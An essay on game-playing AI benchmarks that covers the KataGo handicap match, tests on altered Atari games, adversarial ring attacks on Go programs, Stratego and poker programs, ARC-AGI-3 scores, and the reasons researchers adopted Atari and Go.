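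In the first game KataGo opened with a strange move, which Shin took as a sign that the program was trying to set traps. By Morse's account Shin then played too defensively, later felt forced to attack, and lost the resulting fight. For the second game Shin chose the flying knife, a long and complicated corner sequence that fills a large part of the board with moves professionals have memorised, often from KataGo's own analysis. This leaves less room for the stronger side to catch up. Shin told reporters afterwards that the plan had worked in the opening but that defeat had seemed likely in the middle of the game. The third game had little fighting.

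The margins give a rough idea of how the two would compare in an even game. If Shin started the second game 18.5 points ahead and won by 4.5, the program gained 14 points during the game. In the third it gained seven. An even game starts at about zero, so Shin would lose if he gave up seven to 14 points. Morse pointed out that a loss of only seven points would have made for a close game if Shin had moved first, with no extra stone and no compensation for White, but added that he did not really believe it.

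This arithmetic is unreliable, partly because a player who is far ahead will give away points on purpose to keep the position simple. Shin might lose fewer in a game where each point counted. KataGo also has a handicap mode that plays riskier moves against a weaker opponent, but the organisers had turned it down. The mode is trained on games in which one copy of the program searches more deeply than the other, so the stronger copy learns which complications the weaker one will miss. Morse thinks KataGo might have won the second game with it.

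Three games are also too few to measure Shin's winning chance precisely. An evenly matched player would win at least two of three games half the time, and the result is compatible with a true winning chance as low as 14%. If Shin's chance had been 10%, like that of the professionals who play FineArt, he would have won at least two games about 3% of the time. So he probably did better than a typical professional would have, though with far more time to think than those casual games allow. The match puts the gap at about two stones for the best human player under these settings, and it gives no reason to think that a person can now win an even match.

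Contrary to a common assumption, Morse thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games. In his view, KataGo was better at judging which of several good-looking positions was best, and it gained most of its points from Shin's tiny errors, often a fraction of a point each. This is one teacher's opinion, but it fits the design of these programs, which use a network trained on millions of games to evaluate the whole board at once. Shin did not exploit the kind of learned weakness that has let amateurs beat KataGo.

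The sponsors plan to hold the match every year and adjust KataGo's settings or the handicap based on the results. Several years of matches would measure the gap in strength between people and programs much better than three games can.

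## Tests on changed games and against adversarial opponents

Shin's match with KataGo, like nearly every Atari result, tested a program under the conditions it had trained for. A program that scores well under those conditions may have learned the skills the game requires, or it may have fitted its behaviour to accidental features of that version. Both kinds of policy score equally well, so playing more games under the same conditions cannot show which one the program learned.

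In Pong, the computer-controlled paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. A learning program can therefore return the ball by following either the ball or the other paddle. Sticky actions disrupt memorised sequences but don't reveal this copying, because the opponent still follows the ball. Maps of the screen areas that influence a network's choices don't reveal it either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

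Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Pong to test whether a program follows the ball or copies the opponent's paddle. They froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the program. This doesn't hurt a program that follows the ball, but one that copies the paddle ends up in the wrong place. Some of the same researchers had found in earlier experiments that Pong programs scored lower when the opponent disappeared or behaved differently.

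### Breakout with the pieces moved

Kansky and colleagues (2017) at the company Vicarious ran an early test of this kind in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C on standard Breakout and then tested it, with no further training, on versions with the same physics but a different layout. They compared it with their own Schema Network, a program that learns small rules of cause and effect, such as that the player scores a point when the ball hits a brick of a certain colour. To act, the program picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the rules to find the actions that lead to it.

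| Version of Breakout | A3C, screen only | A3C, with object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

What a Schema Network learns about paddles and balls in Breakout still applies when the paddle is moved slightly higher. A3C plays worse after the same change because it learned which action to take for each image, and moving the paddle changes the images.

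In another test, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one. The bricks were in random positions during training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C averaged 1.6 with object labels and −3.8 without.

A3C had trained for 200,000 frames, which is less than an hour of play and a thousandth of DQN's usual allowance. The first row has no scores for the standard game, so it is impossible to say how much skill A3C lost through the changes and how much it never had. The Schema Network also received a list of labelled object parts, so it never had to interpret a picture.

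### The games' own variations

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used variations that came with the games. Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty levels, and the ALE offers 414 combinations across 48 games. The games' designers made these versions to entertain people, not to make a program fail.

The researchers trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of four games and then tested it on other versions. They also trained new networks on each of those versions, which shows how hard each one is for DQN. The table gives averages over five runs for six of the nine versions.

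| Change | Default version | Changed version, same network | Changed version, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero: start at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

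The most informative rows are those where a new network does about as well as on the default game. In Space Invaders with moving shields, a new network scored 754, so this version is no harder for DQN. The network from the default version scored 259, barely above the 193 points earned by holding down the best single button. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the old network lost half its score in the version where cars change speed, while a new one lost almost nothing. The drop in Hero is weaker evidence, since level 5 is much harder for any network.

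Farebrother and colleagues also tested DQN every 500,000 frames during training. In the Freeway versions with buses, its score rose and then fell while its score on the default version kept improving, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The researchers tried two standard remedies together. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Both make it harder for the network to rely on a few precise details. The score rose from 0.2 to 5.8 in Freeway with faster traffic and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields. It fell from 43 to 31 in Breakout with hidden bricks. The researchers had chosen the strength of both remedies on Freeway, so the gains there probably overstate the benefit.

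Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new version from the old weights, worked much better. In Freeway with faster traffic, the regularised network scored 25.4 after 50 million further frames, while a new network scored 7.5 after 100 million. At the same total of 100 million frames, fine-tuning beat a fresh start in six of the nine versions. So DQN's network had learned something reusable about the game, although its policy did not transfer to the new versions.

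### Easier games

Most of the built-in variations make a game harder or at least no easier, and a lower score on a harder game is not surprising. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that simplify a game. The games' source code is not public, so they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 200 variations. One stops all the cars in Freeway, another removes the deadly monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, and a third lines up the ice floes in Frostbite and holds them still. Others shift the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice.

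DQN, C51 and several other programs trained for 200 million frames per game with sticky actions. When they were tested on about 30 variations of 17 games, every program's average score fell significantly.

They then recruited about 130 people online to check that the variations were easier. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, in most of them by a lot. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. Among the programs that learn from pixels, IMPALA, a DeepMind program with a more elaborate network, held up best, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

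The contrast with people is real but somewhat exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and most programs did badly. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. Beginners with half an hour of practice also have more room to improve than a program that already plays well. Averaged over all the variations, IMPALA still scored above the human reference. The paper's title depends on a footnote that defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplifications like these. But none of this explains why a program would do worse when a game gets easier.

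Another remedy is to give the program a list of objects, with their positions, sizes and colours, instead of pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these programs. The best of them, SCoBots, uses simple branching rules to make decisions, and its performance fell by about 20% overall. Changes to how a game works still lowered the performance of all the object-based programs a good deal. An object list removes misleading details of the picture, but it still includes the height of the opponent's paddle, so a program can copy that height from the list as easily as from the screen.

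### JAXtari: games that researchers can edit

Researchers cannot make every change by editing the console's memory, because some features, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo, are not stored there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 45 Atari games rewritten from scratch, so researchers can edit the code directly to move the ladders, swap the pictures or take points away for punching. The games run on graphics processors, so a standard learning program can play 100 million steps in under an hour when it is given pixels and in under 17 minutes when it is given lists of objects.

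Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified versions. Scores fell in most cases, including when the games were simplified or only the graphics had changed. This extends the HackAtari result to a wider range of changes, though the main experiments did not include human players for comparison.

The rewritten games closely copy the originals, with small differences in timing and collisions. Programs learn at similar rates on both, but Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on one version does not simply carry over to the other, which is itself an example of the weakness they study. They also warn that some modifications are not fair tests. If punching suddenly loses points, a network that keeps punching is still following the rules it trained on. Its low score shows that it can't adapt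 to new rules, not that it misunderstood the old ones.

Fast, editable games also make it practical to train on many variations at once, so that accidental features stop being reliable. Delfosse and colleagues suggest this remedy but do not test it in their main experiments.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, researchers exposed a similar weakness by changing only the opponent. Go had seemed a good candidate for avoiding such weaknesses, because a program that learns by self-play always faces an opponent that is trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Tesauro had worried that, in games without dice, self-play could settle on play that works only against itself.

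*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* strongly supports that worry. A team from MIT, Berkeley and the research organisation FAR AI trained an adversarial program against KataGo, using KataGo's own training method with a few changes. The program played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on chosen positions but not seeing its weights. The program started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to a strong KataGo, so the team first matched it with an early, weak version. As its win rate rose, they moved on to later versions and then let KataGo search more deeply.

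The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but few Go players would call these real wins because they relied on a quirk of scoring. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, stones that human players would agree are dead still count unless the opponent captures them. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead on points. The team then barred KataGo from passing until it had nothing left to settle, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

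A new adversary trained against this protected version gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring, but its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
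| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 96% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the version with the passing rule, and the last two are for ordinary KataGo, which lost 97% of its games at 4,096 simulations. The team estimates that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but it clearly wins more often than not. Deeper search helps KataGo less than one might expect, probably because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

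The adversary is a poor Go player. It trained only against KataGo, so it never had to learn how to beat someone who notices a threatened ring and defends it. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put every player on a single scale.

People can also exploit the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, who played KataGo in the ordinary way, needed two extra stones himself.

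Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it loses to amateurs. People have since used ring attacks to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai, another strong program.

### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 simulations a move. After about 1,150 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

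Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own patch, after more training. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a series of attacks. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, might lead the network to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defence.

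| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's patch, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's patch, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's patch, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
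| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

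Convolution cannot be the sole cause, because the transformer program was also vulnerable to ring attacks. That program won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues rated it at the level of top human players when it searched deeply. They suspect that self-play itself is responsible, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to create the positions that would reveal them.

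KataGo's patch made attacks harder, and deeper search worked better against some attacks than it had before. FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. KataGo also quickly learned to resist any one fixed attack, but changes to the ring's shape that people hardly notice were enough to beat it again.

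The new adversary in the fifth row of the table needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it beat, but that network's total includes all of KataGo's earlier training. Within the nine rounds alone, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore thought that a way to generate many different attacks with less computation might eventually make a Go program secure. They also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack.

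Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether the weakness is still there. KataGo's training site announced a new, very strong large network in April 2026, but the latest network in the published tests by Tseng and colleagues dates from May 2024. In August, the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported Ke Jie's livestream claim that people could now beat the strongest programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. Ke did not present game records or say which version had lost. Pelrine had already beaten a program with that handicap more than three years earlier, so Ke may have been describing an old result.

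### How much the failures count against the programs

DQN's designers trained a separate network for each game and never tested one on a changed version, and a common defence of the Atari programs is that nobody promised transfer. The designers' main claim was about the learning method, and altered games don't undermine it, because the same method also learns most of the altered versions. They do undermine the idea that a network with a high score in Breakout has learned how balls and paddles work. The 2015 paper had encouraged that idea with its statement that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations", a phrase that Blüml and colleagues quote against it. Lake and colleagues had argued from Frostbite that DQN did not build a model of a game's objects, and the altered games are more direct evidence for their view.

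This defence does not work for Go, because the adversary plays legal moves on an ordinary board against a program trained to win such games.

People also fail on unfamiliar versions, as the Ms. Pac-Man players did with a new maze. The players in Dubey's experiment took ten times as long once the researchers had disguised the objects. But people recover faster than the agents do. In Freeway with faster traffic, the regularised DQN needed 10 million further frames, about 46 hours of play, to reach 20 points, while the people in the HackAtari study had 15 minutes with each variation. In Go, a short explanation can teach a beginner to defend a ring, whereas KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the same attack can work again.

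The strongest defense of KataGo is that its average play is still far better than any person's. Enthusiasts and professionals used it for years after 2019 without anyone exploiting the ring, as far as the team that found it could tell. The weakness hardly matters for studying ordinary games. AlphaGo's and Master's victories also stand, because their opponents were trying to win by good play and lost. But "superhuman" describes strength against opponents who play in the usual way, and does not mean that no person can win. A program's average strength is a poor guide to how badly it can play against someone who has looked for a weakness.

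Ke said on the same livestream that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness at the time. That is possible, because the ring attack works on programs from several developers that learned by similar methods. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

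## The historical record: why researchers copied these benchmarks

Unlike AlphaGo, DQN was available to outsiders, because DeepMind published its code with the 2015 paper and anyone could download the Arcade Learning Environment. Other researchers could check the Atari results on their own machines and try to beat them. Many did, and some of the larger laboratories looked for harder games.

### The spread of Atari and its software

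Crossref, which tracks citations between scholarly publications, showed about 22,400 citations of the 2015 DQN paper in April 2026, or roughly 2,000 a year. Citations overstate how many people used the benchmark, because a paper on robots may cite DQN in its introduction and never run an Atari game. Counts of experiments measure use more directly. Delfosse and colleagues, who built the editable JAXtari games, chart the ALE as the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They had a reason to stress its importance because they were offering a faster replacement, but Machado and colleagues had already found hundreds of papers that used it by 2017.

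Shared software made the games easy to adopt. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, which Brockman, Cheung and colleagues described in *OpenAI Gym*. Gym gives every task the same two basic commands. One starts a new episode and returns the first observation. The other takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. A researcher who had written a learning program for Pong could move it to Breakout by changing the name of the game, and to a simulated robot with some more work. Volunteers continued Gym as Gymnasium, and JAXtari still follows Gym's conventions ten years later.

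Google researchers, including Castro and Bellemare, released Dopamine in 2018. It contains short, readable versions of DQN, Rainbow and two related programs, together with their training results on 60 games. One DQN run took about a week per game on a graphics processor, so having these results to compare against saved a small group months of computing.

Some of the early imitation was DeepMind building on its own work. Two of the four creators of the ALE, Bellemare and Joel Veness, also co-wrote the 2015 DQN paper. DeepMind researchers introduced five of the six additions that Rainbow combined, and A3C, MuZero and Agent57 also came from DeepMind. The number of follow-up papers therefore reflects both how persuasive outsiders found the benchmark and how many people Google paid to work on it.

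### StarCraft, Dota and poker

After Go, the large laboratories chose video games with hidden information, long matches and very many possible actions. In StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program that first learned to imitate human games and then trained against a "league" of other networks. Some of these networks trained only to find weaknesses in the main players, which then had to learn to defend themselves. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server, though below the best professionals. The league was an early attempt to fix the kind of weakness that the ring attack later exposed in KataGo.

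OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map. Its program, OpenAI Five, learned almost entirely by self-play over ten months, without search and without human games. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the program had not mastered the full game.

Poker programs came from a separate tradition, based on game theory. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. These programs search as well, but they can't simply choose the move that leads to the best position, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards. They therefore track the probability of every possible private hand. In hold'em, a player holds two of the 52 cards, which makes 52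 × 51 / 2, or 1,326, possible hands. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the computation this requires grows with the amount of hidden information. In Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

### Stratego

DeepMind attempted Stratego without search. Its program, DeepNash, reached third place among the players on Gravon, an online platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Sokota and colleagues then brought search back by replacing the full bookkeeping with samples. Their program, Ataraxos, has a policy and value network trained by self-play and a second network, the belief network, which learns from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. To choose a move, Ataraxos does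 the following:

1. The belief network generates a set of plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. The program plays out each candidate move under each arrangement and values the positions it reaches.
3. It treats these values as if they came from training, and shifts the probabilities for this one decision towards the moves that did well.

Hidden information also tends to make self-play cycle through strategies, because a strategy that beats the current opponent loses to a later one. Sokota and colleagues countered this by making large changes to the policy early in training and small ones later. They also added a penalty that keeps play varied and shrinks at the same rate as the policy changes.

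Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in a 20-game match with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. The match was better designed than AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol because it lasted three weeks, Niemeijer could study the program between games, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. He also earned an extra $100 for each win. If the two had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Ataraxos would have had a 17 / 65,536 chance, or about 0.03%, of winning at least 15 of the 16. The equivalent chance for AlphaGo's 4–1 result is 19%. Three weeks is still far less than the training that went into the attacks on KataGo, so the match doesn't rule out a similar weakness.

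*Nature* published the work in 2026. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) gives the cost of both programs, quoting a report by Ars Technica. The DeepNash figure is an estimate by the Ataraxos team.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 of Google's chips for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 GPUs for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | A few thousand dollars |
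| Games of self-play | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Search during play | No | Yes |

University groups can now get results that once took a large company. Straka, Lisý and Schmid, working in Prague, trained a program to play an online strategy game in seven days on four GPUs (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The Prague group also released a simulator for other researchers, much as the Alberta group had done for Atari.

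### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games for language models

Researchers have recently begun testing language models on games as well. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Each game has several levels, and the player gets no instructions and no statement of the goal. The benchmark has many of the same parts as the ALE (a set of varied games, a screen, a few buttons and a human reference score), and its designers changed the rules at the points where critics had attacked the Atari results. This resemblance does not prove that the benchmark descends from the ALE, because its designers trace the idea to a 2019 paper by François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, which defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills.

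An Atari score ignores how much a program practised, so DQN's 924 hours per game cost it nothing. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action the player takes on first meeting a game. If the human reference needs *h* actions to finish a level and the program needs *a*, the program earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap that applies when the program is faster. A program that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation also keeps 110 of the 135 games private, which comes close to the split that Bellemare and colleagues had proposed for Atari.

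The foundation's statement that people can solve all of the games means that some untrained people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. A typical person would probably not finish all of them.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. Within nine months, the scores were very different. The table gives results on the foundation's own tests for two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, an adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

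| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which adds that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*. The gap between the two set-ups is as large as any Machado and colleagues found in Atari. A model that forgets why it made its last move has to work out the rules again, and each repeated experiment lowers its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6, an earlier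 model, whose scores rose when the company turned on the settings that retain reasoning and condense long histories.

The foundation's annual contest has tighter limits, including no internet access. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scoring 75.56 on its public leaderboard with an openly available language model that records confirmed rules and failed guesses in files as it plays. Unlike DQN, the model learns the rules without changing its weights during a game.

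Most of the foundation's precautions concern its 25 public games. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reported that trivial strategies can win all of them. Ten games can reportedly be won with a single blind action, eight by repeating one action 50 to 200 times, and the rest with a short probe or a slightly longer routine. The claim needs independent checking. In 18 of the 25 games, sending a click without coordinates triggers a software fault that registers a win, and some of the one-step wins seem to come from this fault. The foundation designed each game with at least six levels, so a single action should not be able to finish a game. Liew also tried 200 random actions in each game and won none of them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ten games need only one action.

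The weaker conclusion, that scores on the public games are weak evidence of intelligence, doesn't depend on Liew. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions, and it refuses to list public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

### Why Atari and Go, and not backgammon, chess or poker?

There are at least four possible reasons why researchers copied these benchmarks. The results may have removed doubt about whether neural networks could learn reliably from reward. The tests may have been convenient because they were inexpensive, shared, and produced a single score that could be compared with a human's. Publicity and money may have drawn people in. Or researchers may have followed the prestige that games have had in artificial intelligence since the first chess programs. All four fit the history of DQN and AlphaGo reasonably well, so testing them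 requires cases that turned out differently. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Case | Settled a doubt about a reusable method | Cheap, shared test | Publicity | Prestige of the game | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Partly | No | Small | Moderate | Little |
| Deep Blue | No | No | Very large | Very high | Little outside chess |
| Poker programs | For small amounts of hidden information | Yes | Moderate | Moderate | Mostly within game theory |
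| AlphaStar | Partly | Shared but expensive | Large | Moderate | Some, mostly on small battles |
| AlphaGo | Yes | No | Very large | High | Large for the method, smaller for the game |
| DQN on Atari | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Low | Very large |

Researchers copied DQN and AlphaGo partly because the results reduced doubts about whether the methods would work. DQN's stable training on 49 games gave researchers a reason to reconsider their preference for linear formulas, and AlphaGo gave them a reason to reconsider their doubts that a program could evaluate Go positions. TD-Gammon had also shown a neural network learning from reward, but few researchers imitated it successfully, probably because its method did badly in other board games. The 2015 DQN paper showed its method working on boxing, racing and shooting games, so readers could see that it transferred before they tried it. The method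 used in poker was sound, but it needed too much computation once the game hid more than a few cards. Deep Blue removed doubt about what a machine could do at chess, but it left other fields little to copy because deep search was decades old and much of the rest was chess knowledge and custom chips.

This is probably the best explanation of why the imitation started, but it is a little too easy to apply in hindsight, since any method nobody copied can be called hard to reuse. The explanation would be stronger if some method had transferred well and been widely copied without a convenient benchmark. AlphaGo Zero comes closest. Groups at Facebook and elsewhere reproduced it at great expense, and others used its combination of search and self-play in other games.

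A convenient, shared test wasn't enough to make researchers copy a benchmark widely. The ALE existed from 2012, but before DQN only a handful of groups, mainly in Alberta and Texas, published results on it. Poker researchers held a regular computer competition from 2006, and their community still remained fairly small.

Convenience is a much better explanation for which benchmark researchers chose once they had decided to work on deep reinforcement learning. AlphaGo was far more famous than DQN, yet Atari, not full-size Go, became the standard benchmark. A university group could train DQN on a few games with a few graphics processors, while AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games. The same pattern appeared within StarCraft II. DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released free tools for it in 2017, but each of AlphaStar's main networks trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs.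 Many academic groups turned instead to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues published in 2019.

Comparing scores with a human's may also have helped, because a reader who has never heard of Q-learning can understand "75% of a human tester's score". This explanation is harder to test. MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, became one of the most used benchmarks after Gym included it, although its scores have no human reference and it required a paid licence until DeepMind bought it and made it free in 2021. So a benchmark can spread without a human comparison and without being free, as long as researchers can easily connect it to their own code.

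**Publicity and money.** In January 2014, about a month after DeepMind posted its paper on seven Atari games, Google bought the company for a reported £400 million. Two months later Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, showed a recording of the Atari program in a TED talk and described it as a reason for his interest. The Atari work plausibly contributed to the purchase, but acquisition talks begin well before a sale, and Google was also buying the team. The purchase mattered for Go, since a small company could hardly have paid for the hardware behind AlphaGo's distributed version.

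The match in Seoul reached a much larger public. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, puts the audience at over 200 million people and credits the match with opening the modern era of AI (*From games to biology and beyond*, 2026). He has a stake in both claims, and the figure presumably includes people who saw only part of one game. Still, the audience was enormous, and governments noticed. Days after the match, South Korea announced about one trillion won (some $860 million at the time) for AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

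For South Korea, the timing and the president's own words make the link to AlphaGo fairly convincing. The link is more doubtful for China's plan. The United States had published its own AI strategy in October 2016, and Chinese companies were already investing heavily, so the Chinese government might have acted at about the same time without AlphaGo. Both South Korea and China funded AI in general, which does not explain why researchers chose Atari games for their experiments.

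Deep Blue is the clearest counterexample to publicity as the main cause. Its match with Kasparov was front-page news around the world, but IBM retired the machine, and no wave of research on its methods followed outside chess. Publicity seems to have little effect on research when there is no reusable method. When there is one, publicity and money probably lead more people to use it, which would explain part of DQN's citation count. It is impossible to tell how much, because many researchers turned to deep networks after they won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and the number of machine learning papers of all kinds rose steeply in the same years.

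**Prestige.** Chess had been a favourite problem since Turing and Claude Shannon wrote about it around 1950, and Go inherited that position. Hurley, in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, quotes the computer scientist Peter Drake, who in 2004 called Go "one of the grand problems of artificial intelligence". This prestige helps explain why DeepMind and Facebook both worked on Go, and why a professional's defeat made news. It can't explain why Atari became the more widely used test, because video games from 1977 had no standing in the field before the ALE.

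The four explanations seem to apply to different parts of the record. Removing the doubt about stability made people willing to try deep reinforcement learning, and convenience determined which test they used. Money and publicity brought in more people, while prestige mostly influenced which games the large laboratories took on. The evidence is only correlational and comes from six cases that differ in many ways at once. We can't observe what would have happened in 2015 if the emulator had been expensive or Google had not been involved. The comparison between Atari and Go is the most informative because the same company introduced both within a few years and in the same journal, so the laboratory's fame can't explain the difference between them.

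### What a common test costs

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, using records from Papers With Code. Within most research areas, papers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets over time. Datasets created at just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Most of these datasets consist of images or text, so the study applies to Atari only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because one university group and three companies (DeepMind, OpenAI and Google) produced nearly all the tools that Atari researchers share.

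This concentration gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the test. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that the ranking of methods can change considerably with the choice of tasks, so a good method may lose out because the fashionable benchmark doesn't suit it. Castro later found the same with subsets of the Atari games. A researcher whose method happens to do well on the 26 games of Atari 100k can publish more easily than one whose method would have done well on the other 31.

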